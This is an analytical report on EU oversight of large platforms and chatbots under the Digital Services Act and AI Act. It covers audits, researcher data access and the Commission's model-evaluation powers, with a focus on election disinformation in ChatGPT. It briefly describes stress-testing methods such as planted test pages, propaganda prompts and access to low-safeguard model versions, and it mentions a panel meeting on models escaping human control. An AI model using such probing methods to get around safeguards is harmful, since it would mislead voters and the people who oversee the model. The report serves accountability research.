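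The auditor has to judge whether the provider identified the right systemic risks, including those specific to a country or language, and whether it tested its assumptions with the people most affected. The auditor also has to judge whether the provider's measures against these risks are effective, partly by comparing how it handled each risk before and after introducing the measures.

The rules leave much of the method to the auditor. It must always examine the provider's controls and analyse evidence of compliance, but it has to test the algorithms only if it has "reasonable doubts" or thinks such tests are necessary. These tests can include scraping the live service or trying to provoke failures.

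The provider must respond to any recommendations within a month, in an audit implementation report. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes what it will do instead. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023), the version adopted before publication in the EU's official journal, gives the rest of the timetable. Within a month of receiving the audit, the provider sends it to the Commission and to the national authority that supervises the DSA where the provider is based, called the Digital Services Coordinator. Within three months, it publishes the audit and its response. It may leave confidential information out of the public version, as well as anything that could endanger security or harm users.

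### The results so far

The first 19 audits came out in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the world's four biggest accounting firms, did 17 of them. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired a smaller specialist called Holistic AI.

*5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* (Scott, 2024) reports that every service except Wikipedia got a negative overall opinion. Yet the auditors found that companies met more than 85% of the requirements on average. Both can be true because each service has around 80 duties. If a service had a 94% chance of avoiding a negative conclusion on each duty, independently of the others, it would still get a negative overall opinion more than 99% of the time.

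Other analyses of the same reports give different counts. A chart in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows that 84% of overall opinions in the first round were negative, or 16 of 19. Zornetta's summary table shows no failed duties at eleven services, including Zalando, but another of her tables lists a failure at Zalando. Such discrepancies are hard to resolve because the reports are long and their formats differ.

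Twenty-three services published audits in the second round, in late 2025. Nineteen got negative overall opinions, Snapchat got a positive one with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat got a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating so many of their practices. KPMG, which is not a neutral observer because it did three of the first-round audits, also analysed the conclusions on individual duties.

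| Duties audited | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All duties, 2024 | 72% | 17% | 11% | Not counted |
| All duties, 2025 | 79% | 15% | 6% | Not counted |
| Assessing systemic risks, 2025 | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reducing systemic risks, 2025 | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were much less likely to give a clean pass on the duties that matter most for disinformation. Excluding cases without a conclusion, fewer than 40% of services got a clean pass for assessing or reducing systemic risks, compared with 79% across all duties. The figure was 87% for keeping the documents behind their risk assessments, which is much easier to check.

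The fall in negative conclusions is weak evidence that the services improved. Four services were new to the audits, and X went from nine failures in 2024 to none after it changed auditors. Wikipedia went from no failures to the highest share of failures of any service, apparently with the same auditor. Wikipedia's 2025 audit gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty in the article, so one failure could count several times.

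A third round of reports came out in late 2026. Tech Policy Press built a public library of the reports for *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). AI assistants can search the library, which gives page references to the originals. This should make it easier to compare what different auditors accepted.

### X's two auditors

X's audits show how much the result depends on the auditor. In its 2024 report, FTI concluded that X had failed to assess and reduce systemic risks properly. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach a negative conclusion on these duties.

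FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommendation, moderation and advertising systems. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but couldn't produce the document. FTI also criticised X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had listed the policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected X to consider whether leaving the posts up also created risk.

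These findings are useful, and an outsider could not have discovered the missing document. But they concern the quality of X's risk assessment, not how much disinformation X's users saw or whether limiting the reach of posts worked.

FTI was more lenient about researchers' access to public data. After reviewing X's internal processes, it concluded that X complied. The Commission had already preliminarily found that X did not comply, and it later fined X for this breach. FTI might have reached a different conclusion if it had followed a sample of applications from start to finish.

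X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises that auditors should often withhold a conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating, and BDO did so. The second audit report that X (2025) published has 86 pages, while FTI's had more than 300.

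Only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the first two rounds of audits. Albert suspects that X wanted a more deferential auditor. The timing fits but doesn't prove this, and some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors regularly.

The industry group justifies withholding conclusions by saying that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Either way, the public loses the auditor's judgement where there is most reason to suspect a problem. An auditor is free to give a conclusion based on its own evidence and note that the Commission may know more.

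KPMG reports that X received a negative overall opinion in 2025 because of the number of investigations, even though there was no negative conclusion on any of its duties. This seems to conflict with the delegated regulation, which reserves a negative opinion for services that failed at least one duty. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position and received no overall opinion.

### Disinformation and AI features

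Auditors have so far treated disinformation mainly as one of the risks that a provider must write about. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors largely checked whether the provider had a formal process and had linked each risk to a measure against it. The companies' own assessments give auditors little to evaluate. Liberties, a European civil-liberties group, compared the first two sets of assessments and found no meaningful progress in how companies described and addressed threats to elections and civic discourse.

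The Code of Conduct on Disinformation should make the audits more specific. For each commitment a provider has accepted, the auditor must measure the agreed indicators and check the provider's figures. The code gained official status in July 2025, probably too late for most of the second round of audits. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* covers the first reports companies have made under the code since then. These are the companies' own accounts of what they do, so the auditors' checks will matter.

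The delegated regulation gives chat features based on large language models as an example of something an auditor may have to examine. It recommends starting with the provider's controls. If those are weak or inconclusive, the auditor should combine several methods, including tests in simulated environments. KPMG notes that AI was a focus of the 2025 reports. But in the comments on systemic risk that KPMG summarises, auditors mostly ask for better documentation, especially of how companies assess new features. The comments don't include rates of false answers.

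Auditors have also avoided deciding which new features need a risk assessment before launch. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies for making that decision, but didn't name any feature that should have been assessed. BDO, which audited X, withheld its conclusions on the duties X was being investigated over, so the audit didn't settle whether X could leave the Grok chatbot out of its risk reports.

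### Who sets the standard?

Many critics doubt that accounting firms are suited to judging harm to an election. These firms know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but judging whether a warning label helps voters takes a different skill. They can hire experts, and providers may choose a research group with the right skills instead, but few organisations meet all the requirements. Zornetta notes that many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the companies they audited.

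A more serious problem is that the auditor bases its criteria on the provider's own benchmarks. Suppose OpenAI's benchmark for election risk were that ChatGPT must show a link to an official site in 95% of conversations about voting. ChatGPT could meet it while still giving users the wrong deadline. An auditor who thought the benchmark too weak could say so, but under the delegated regulation, remarks on a benchmark normally lead to a "positive with comments" conclusion. To give a negative conclusion, the auditor would have to argue that OpenAI's measures were ineffective, with no official standard to cite.

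When the Commission consulted on the rules, the large auditing firms warned that setting their own criteria would make results harder to compare and could compromise their independence. Some respondents suggested that third parties set the criteria, but the Commission chose flexibility so that good practice could develop.

Without common criteria, auditors may mean different things by a pass. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audits of eight platforms on the fairly simple duty to let influencers label their advertising. All eight passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and checked it with varying rigour. Auditors could differ far more over which measures against disinformation are "effective".

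Redaction makes these choices harder to check. A reader of the public version may not be able to tell whether an auditor had little evidence or had good evidence that the company redacted. The Commission can see the evidence, so redaction hinders outside researchers more than it hinders enforcement.

### Samples of 25

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) examines how the first-round auditors chose their samples. EY, whose reports give the most detail, typically checked 25 items when it had more than 250 to choose from, and at least 15 more if it found a problem. KPMG and Deloitte disclosed less about how they set their sample sizes. Deloitte's audit of Zalando describes a test of 16 notices.

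Twenty-five items may be enough to check whether a system sends a required confirmation, because such a system tends to work nearly every time or fail often. But 25 is far too few to measure the error rate of a chatbot's answers. Gardner found that 5.9% of answers across seven products could lead someone to lose their vote. If ChatGPT had that error rate, a random sample of 25 answers would contain no such error about 22% of the time. If the true rate were 1%, the sample would contain none 78% of the time. Even when a sample of 25 contains no errors, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate extends to 13%.

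Sekwenz and colleagues propose drawing a separate sample for each risk. For elections, an auditor would sample content from the weeks before a vote, in every relevant country and language. Two people would grade each item separately, and a panel of experts would settle their disagreements. On social media, the auditor would look at posts both before and after moderation, since a sample of what remains online would miss the posts that filters removed.

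The proposal would fix the most obvious weakness in the current audits, but Sekwenz and colleagues haven't tried it on a platform, so its cost and results are unknown. The closest practice they found was in Snapchat's own risk assessment. Snapchat takes random samples every day to estimate how common rule-breaking content is, with a margin of error of five percentage points.

### What the audits are good for

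The audits work best on duties where compliance can be checked. Deloitte applied Zalando's own counting method to its internal data and got different numbers from Zalando's public report. Deloitte couldn't verify LinkedIn's published moderation figures because the company had no documented list of the systems that produced them. Only someone with inside access could have found either problem, and a regulator can follow up on both. Scott considers the audits more useful than the companies' risk assessments, which mostly repeat published policies.

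The Commission describes the audits as one of several sources of evidence for regulators. They seem useful for that purpose because they put a company's explanations on record and force it to respond to criticism. However, an auditor's positive opinion on systemic risk is weak evidence that a service is safe.

The Commission could improve the audits without changing the DSA, because it can amend the delegated regulation itself. It could set minimum sample sizes, require direct tests of AI features, and state when an auditor may withhold a conclusion. Critics can ask for these changes now, as the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* invites evidence for an evaluation of the law.

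### Auditing ChatGPT's election risk

A serious audit of ChatGPT's election risk would start with a random sample of real questions from people in the EU, drawn from OpenAI's logs in each of the EU's 24 official languages. The auditor would check the answers against official election rules and count refusals separately. If about 6% of answers contained a serious error, 240 answers per language, or 5,760 in total, would measure the rate in each language to within about three percentage points. If two people each spent three minutes grading every answer, the grading would take about 580 hours, which a large auditing firm could easily manage.

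The auditor would then have to find out which safeguards work. In a test environment, OpenAI could run the same questions with its official voting information switched on and off. The auditor should also compare answers with and without web search, plant harmless test pages to see how easily ChatGPT picks them up, and repeatedly try to make it write campaign propaganda. If OpenAI changed the model during the year, the auditor would need samples from before and after the change.

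The rules don't guarantee that OpenAI's auditor will do all this. Independent testers can make it more likely by publishing evidence that ChatGPT gives voters wrong dates, which could give the auditor the "reasonable doubts" that make direct tests compulsory. They should publish their questions and ChatGPT's answers in enough detail for the auditor to rerun the test inside the company.

The first audit covers a period that starts four months after the Commission notified OpenAI of ChatGPT's designation, and the auditor must finish its report within a year of the period's start. If the notification came on 31 August 2026, the day of the designation, the period starts at the end of December 2026 and the report is due by the end of December 2027. OpenAI would then have until about the end of March 2028 to publish it. The audit will cover the French presidential election in spring 2027, but voters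 may have to wait almost a year after the vote to read its findings.

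## How does a researcher obtain internal data under the Digital Services Act?

A researcher who wants internal data from a designated service such as ChatGPT or Google Search applies to a national regulator. If the regulator approves the project, it formally asks the provider to share specified data, and the provider has no express right to refuse. Article 40(4) of the DSA created this procedure, which opened in October 2025. It could give auditors search logs and internal test results without the provider's consent. But regulators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

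### Who can apply

The law, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, sets seven conditions for access to internal data. Five largely match those for public data under Article 40(12): independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding, data security, a proportionate request and a focus on systemic risks in the EU. The other two require researchers to belong to a research organisation and publish their results free of charge. Researchers may study both the risks and a provider's measures against them, and they can work anywhere in the world, according to a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute.

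Researchers must belong to a research organisation, which excludes many of the people who audit chatbots. EU copyright law defines a research organisation as a university, research institute or other body whose main goal is scientific research, or teaching that involves research. It must also either be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A newsroom's main goal is to publish news, so NPR probably wouldn't qualify. NewsGuard has the added problem of selling services to AI companies. *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that disclosing a commercial interest is not enough.

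It is less clear whether campaign groups qualify. The Irish regulator accepts that the definition may include civil society organisations that do scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. AlgorithmWatch has a fair case for inclusion because it has its own research team, but a group that runs a single chatbot test before an election has a weaker one. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) lists restrictive interpretations of who counts as a researcher among the main obstacles to access.

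A group that doesn't qualify can still request public data. It could also ask a university to apply for internal data, but vetted researchers can't share that data with anyone outside the application. A journalist who suggested the project would have to wait for the published results.

Users' conversations are sensitive enough to justify strict rules, but the law already requires applicants to show separately that they can protect the data. A newsroom that could meet that requirement is excluded because of the kind of organisation it is.

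A lack of money also keeps some researchers from obtaining data. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, describe a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win grants, and need grants to pay for the time and legal help that an application takes.

### From the application to the data

Each application covers one service, so a team that wants to compare ChatGPT with Google's AI Overviews has to apply twice. Researchers can apply through the regulator in their own country, which gives an initial opinion, but the regulator where the provider is based makes the decision. For ChatGPT that is the Irish regulator, which was already responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán (2025).

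The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) fills in the procedure. The table combines its time limits with those in the DSA.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Regulator | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Ask for changes to the formal request | Provider | 15 days |
| Decide on those changes | Regulator | 15 days |
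| Ask for mediation | Provider | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Finish the mediation | Both | 40 working days |

The regulator's formal request, which the law calls a "reasoned request", describes the data and sets the start date, end date and conditions of access. The regulator publishes an overview of each request, but the Irish regulator doesn't publish details of applications it rejects.

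A provider can ask for changes only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing the data would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The regulator then considers how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already prevent it. Under the delegated regulation, commercial considerations can change how the provider gives access but don't automatically justify a refusal.

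If the provider disagrees with the regulator's decision, it can propose mediation at its own expense. The regulator can decline, and its decision stands if the mediation fails. Using every step in the table would add about four months to the process. The provider could also go to court, or use the appeal routes in Ireland's broadcasting law, as the law firm Matheson notes in an article on Mondaq. A company with a large legal team could probably delay access for much longer than four months.

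The regulator also decides how researchers will see the data. The provider might send them files or let them work in a secure processing environment, from which they can't take the data. Either the provider or another organisation can run this environment. Another organisation would be better for an audit of ChatGPT, because the operator must log what researchers do, and OpenAI would otherwise be logging the work of its own auditors.

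Once access begins, the provider can't forbid standard analytical tools or add conditions of its own. It must also supply any documentation researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and records of changes to its systems.

Researchers can't use the data for another project or show it to peer reviewers, and they have to apply again to add a colleague or extend the period of access. Readers will therefore have to trust the team's grading of any answers they can't see.

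### What happened to the first applications

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe a rejected request for TikTok data. They and a colleague, all from Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on the platform, and in particular whether hidden influencer marketing and livestreams had unfairly promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to get through TikTok's research interface. They also asked for internal material, including the posts that users had reported and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

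The team applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator's rejection arrived on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later. The application had failed five of the seven conditions:

- The researchers hadn't proved their affiliation.
- They hadn't said enough about their independence from commercial interests.
- They hadn't shown that they could keep the data secure and confidential.
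- They hadn't justified the data and the time frames.
- They hadn't explained how they would publish results while protecting personal data.

Goanta and Iamnitchi failed the affiliation test even though they worked full-time at universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. The other failures seem more serious. They had applied the standards that had won them research grants, and concluded that an Article 40(4) application has to be closer to a legal filing. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

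This case is weak evidence about how a well-prepared team would do, because the researchers applied before much of the official guidance existed and were partly testing the process. But two of them had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work, so even well-informed applicants misjudged what the regulator wanted.

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most applications sought data from social media platforms, and the risks they covered included AI features. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, no researcher had yet obtained access but regulators were getting closer to granting it. Four months later, Bruns reported that regulators still hadn't approved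 any applications and that they go through several rounds with researchers before considering approval.

The May figure appears to be the latest official count. The procedure was still changing at the end of the year, when the Irish regulator published a third version of its guidance on its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* page.

In the week the procedure opened, AlgorithmWatch applied for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many read only the AI Overview, Google's AI-written answer. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, Google said it wouldn't show AI Overviews for news or political topics, but several appeared in the group's September 2025 tests and named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor, months after he left office.

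AlgorithmWatch sent its request to the German regulator, but the Irish regulator makes the final decision because Google's European company is in Ireland. A decision or a notice of delay was due by about the end of February 2026. There seems to be no public record of the outcome. If Bruns's report is right, no regulator had approved the request by mid-September, though it may have been rejected or may still have been under review. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is using the procedure, but this is probably true only in the sense that the group has applied.

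This was also AlgorithmWatch's second attempt. On 17 February 2024, when the right was originally due to take effect, it had asked for data about chatbots and the European Parliament elections. The detailed rules came 20 months later, well after the elections.

### What counts as "data"?

An application that meets every other requirement could still fail if the material requested isn't "data", a word that neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines. Annabell (2026) studied how companies with designated services have used this gap in *Regulating a floating signifier*. Booking.com and Amazon argued that data should mean only raw quantitative datasets. Meta argued that companies shouldn't have to create new data for researchers.

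The companies' catalogues of available data also differ. Zalando's includes tests of new features and documents on content moderation, while Meta's and Google's mostly link to existing datasets and interfaces. Bruns describes the catalogues published so far as highly superficial. Researchers can request data that isn't listed, but those who rely on a sparse catalogue may not know what else to ask for.

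In *Seeing in the dark*, Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026) argue for a broad reading because researchers can't specify exactly what they need from a system they have never seen inside. They want access to data about how a whole platform works, as well as samples of individual users' activity. The Irish regulator's guidance is encouraging, though not binding. It states that researchers may request "any type of data" if they meet the conditions.

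The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 also supports a broad reading, because it defines data as any digital representation of acts, facts or information, which would include a text file of instructions. But the delegated regulation borrows that law's definition of a secure processing environment and not its definition of data, so a court might decide the omission was deliberate.

Recital 13 of the delegated regulation is the best guide to what data researchers can request. Its list of examples isn't exhaustive, and it was written with social media and online shops in mind. The table applies it to five things a chatbot auditor might want.

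| Request | Closest example in recital 13 | Provider's likely objection | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of conversations | Records of what users saw and did | Users' confidentiality | Strong |
| Internal test results | Results of tests on new features before release | Trade secrets | Strong |
| Source-ranking rules | Data on content recommendations | Trade secrets and manipulation | Moderate |
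| System instructions | Data on content moderation systems | They are not a dataset, and could help people evade safeguards | Moderate |
| Right to query the model | None | The answers don't exist yet | Weak |

A conversation includes both what a user asked and what the chatbot showed, so it closely matches the examples in recital 13, as do the pages that a search returned. Privacy is the main difficulty. The regulator must check that the researchers have a legal basis for processing personal data, including sensitive details such as political opinions.

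The recital describes internal test results almost word for word, since it mentions A/B tests, which compare two versions of a feature. OpenAI might argue that a new model isn't a "feature", but a new model can change ChatGPT's answers more than a feature such as a new button can. A researcher's safest request would be for results that OpenAI already has. If OpenAI never tested election answers in Polish, it could truthfully reply that it has no such data, and that reply would be worth publishing.

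Source-ranking rules are harder for researchers to obtain. Article 40(3) lets regulators demand an explanation of how a provider's algorithms work, but Article 40(4) gives researchers no equivalent right. OpenAI could argue that the law therefore reserves the rules for regulators, and that if the rules leaked, they would help propagandists.

If researchers obtain search logs, the provider must also supply the documentation they need to understand them, and the delegated regulation specifically mentions changelogs. A dated list of ranking changes would let researchers check whether citations of Russian state outlets rose after a particular change, so they may not need the ranking rules themselves. The provider can propose an alternative if a document would expose a significant weakness.

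An earlier case shows why such a list matters. Around the 2020 US election, Meta carried out research with outside academics. According to an analysis cited by Pierri and colleagues, this research made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because it didn't disclose that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms.

System instructions are the text that a provider gives the model before a conversation begins. An instruction such as "send questions about voting to official sites" serves much the same purpose as a social network's moderation guidelines, and the recital's phrase "content moderation systems and processes" arguably covers both. The rejected TikTok application included a request for internal guidelines, but the five reasons for the rejection that Goanta and Iamnitchi report don't make clear whether guidelines count as data. OpenAI's security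 argument is a reasonable objection to publishing the full instructions, but a weaker one to letting a few researchers read the election rules in a secure environment.

A request to put new questions to the model would be the most useful for some audits but is the least likely to succeed. Article 40(4) gives access to data, and a model's answer to a new question doesn't exist until the model generates it. The delegated regulation's examples of valid reasons for not supplying data include that the data doesn't exist. Researchers could run their own software over stored conversations, but probably couldn't make OpenAI run August's model again on questions of their choice. The firm that OpenAI hires for its yearly DSA audit has a stronger right, because it can demand access to test environments.

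### A model application for ChatGPT

Suppose a French university team wants to know how often ChatGPT gave people in France wrong information about voting procedures before the 2027 presidential election, and whether OpenAI's safeguards reduced the errors. This question fits the DSA well because it concerns both a risk the Act lists and a measure against that risk.

Each researcher would attach proof of employment, in English or Irish. A fictional application written for teaching, *Example DSA Model Application TikTok*, also includes the university's statutes to prove its research mission. The team would list every grant with its amount, and declare that nobody on the project has a commercial interest in OpenAI or its competitors. It would then request:

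- 1,500 conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web to answer a question about how, when or where to vote
- the pages that each search returned, the pages that ChatGPT cited, the date and the model version
- a dated list of changes to ChatGPT's election safeguards and source ranking during the campaign
- the results of any tests of election answers that OpenAI ran before making those changes

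The application is limited to conversations that include a web search because ChatGPT's designation clearly covers them. Half the conversations would come from before a change in the safeguards and half from after it. The team could find a likely date for the change by checking OpenAI's announcements or by asking ChatGPT the same questions every day.

The application has to justify the number of conversations it requests. If 6% of answers contained a serious error before the change and 3% did afterwards, about 750 conversations from each period would usually be enough to detect the difference. A random sample of all conversations would be far less proportionate, because the team would need about 300,000 conversations to find 1,500 relevant ones. This estimate uses the rate from a few weeks before the midterms, when about 0.51% of Claude's US conversations concerned elections.

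OpenAI would therefore have to select conversations using a list of French search terms that the team supplies. Botero Arcila and colleagues warn that keyword searches find only what researchers know to look for. The team could reduce this problem by also asking for any topic labels that OpenAI already attaches to conversations.

The regulator will want to know why the team can't put its own questions to ChatGPT. The team should explain in its application that such a test wouldn't show what real voters ask or what answers they get.

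For security, OpenAI would remove names and account details, and the team would read the conversations in an environment run by another organisation. The team would export only totals and submit an assessment of the risks to users' privacy. Two people would grade each answer against the official election rules, taking 150 hours in all at three minutes per answer. Six months of access should be enough for the grading and analysis.

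The team would publish its results free of charge, along with its answer key, its grading guide and some invented examples. Peer reviewers couldn't see the real conversations, but they could check whether the guide made sense, and other auditors could use it to grade ChatGPT's answers to their own questions.

A decision on an application filed in the first week of January 2027 would be due around the end of April, so the results couldn't help voters in the spring election. They could still influence OpenAI's next risk assessment. The delay could also bias the sample, because OpenAI may no longer have chats that users deleted, and people who delete their chats may ask different questions from those who don't.

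The team should request the system instructions in a separate application, which the rules allow. OpenAI would be more likely to contest that request, and filing it separately would keep a dispute lasting four months or more from delaying access to the conversations.

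## What does the AI Act add, and how do the United States and Britain compare?

The AI Act lets the European Commission put its own questions to a company's model with as much access as the company's staff have, which vetted researchers under the DSA probably can't do. The Act gives outside researchers no such right, though they can send the Commission evidence or ask the company for access. They have even less to rely on in the United States and Britain.

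### From the service to the model

The DSA applies to ChatGPT because of what the service does and how many people use it. The AI Act's main duties for chatbot companies apply to the underlying model. OpenAI therefore has duties for its model even when a newspaper uses it in an election chatbot that the DSA designation probably doesn't cover.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, classed under the Act as models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke failures. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

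The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

"Systemic risk" is narrower in the AI Act than in the DSA, because the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. An old, weak model that gives millions of voters the wrong election date creates a systemic risk under the DSA, but probably not under the AI Act, since the error doesn't depend on advanced capabilities.

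A law amending the AI Act was published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It gives the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, sole responsibility for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. The office also supervises AI built into services designated under the DSA. It therefore oversees both ChatGPT and the models behind it.

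The AI Act's rules for the service itself are limited. Chatbots must tell users they are dealing with AI, and providers must mark AI-generated content. The Act also bans certain harmful systems, including some that manipulate people, but it doesn't set a maximum rate of false answers.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Office's wider role in supervising services |
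| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on models |
| 10 August 2026 | Detailed rules for evaluating a model |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on sale before August 2025 |

### What the Commission can demand

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, which is now in force, the Commission can start by requesting the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.

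*Article 92* of the AI Act sets out the stronger power, which lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the board of national representatives. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include the model's weights, the computers that run it and everything the provider's employees can see. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This addresses a weakness of the voluntary agreements described earlier, under which the company may be able to watch its auditors and prepare for the next test.

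When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. NewsGuard's sales to AI companies would count against it, and even an unpaid evaluator would have to declare an access agreement. Experts must also not disclose confidential information, so an academic who joined an evaluation might be unable to publish the most interesting results.

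A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The DSA's maximum fine is 6% of turnover. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model.

### The scientific panel

Outside experts have one formal way to prompt an evaluation, through the scientific panel that the AI Act created. The panel has 60 members, most of them academics, according to the European Commission. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members, at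 least 31, to vote for an alert. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf.

The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk before it can send an alert to the AI Office, so published black-box tests could be enough. Its members include Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies how misinformation spreads online, and Miles Brundage, who led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. But the panel's special meeting in October 2026 dealt with models escaping human control and AI that improves itself, and a team with evidence about propaganda would compete with those subjects for attention. The AI Office also doesn't have to act on an alert.

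### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Commission spokesman said in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright.

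*EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that the Commission asked leading developers, among other things, what access they give outside evaluators and whether they follow up on the evaluators' safety recommendations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents. None of the reported questions is specifically about disinformation.

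The Commission doesn't seem to have evaluated a model under Article 92 yet. Uuk describes an open letter that civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament sent to the European Council, which brings together the EU's national leaders. The signatories want the Commission's requests to lead to evaluations and, if necessary, fines, and they want the EU to build its own capacity to check companies' claims.

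Staff shortages may limit how many evaluations the AI Office can do. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. The office will probably focus its first evaluations on the hacking incidents that prompted its questions, because those incidents were more dramatic than a rise in propaganda citations.

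### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta hasn't signed at all, as Tech Policy Press notes. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties, but Christoph expects them to get more requests for information.

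The safety chapter commits signatories to using outside evaluators both before and after they release a model.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators get | Access to the model, relevant information such as training data and system instructions, and usually at least 20 working days | Free access to the strongest public version and to the version with the fewest safeguards |
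| Who chooses them | The provider | The provider, using criteria that it publishes |
| When the provider can skip this | The model is no riskier than an earlier one, or no qualified evaluator can be found | The model is no riskier than an earlier one |

Access to a model version with few safeguards would help auditors study disinformation. They could measure how persuasive its propaganda is, then repeat the test on the public version to see how much the safeguards help. An auditor with only the public version can't easily tell whether poor results come from the model's limited ability or from its safeguards.

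Signatories also promise not to punish these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. This is a kind of safe harbour, with conditions such as not disrupting the service. A company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 working days (about six weeks), which is less than half the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

These promises have large gaps. The provider chooses the evaluators, and a newsroom that tests ChatGPT from an ordinary account probably isn't protected. The code also lets providers decide how much access is enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, and that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

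The safety chapter covers models, though companies should also consider the products that use them. Evaluators may therefore get a version of the model with few safeguards, but not the search logs or source-ranking rules. If the model works properly but a search engine supplies it with propaganda, they could miss the cause.

### Is disinformation "harmful manipulation"?

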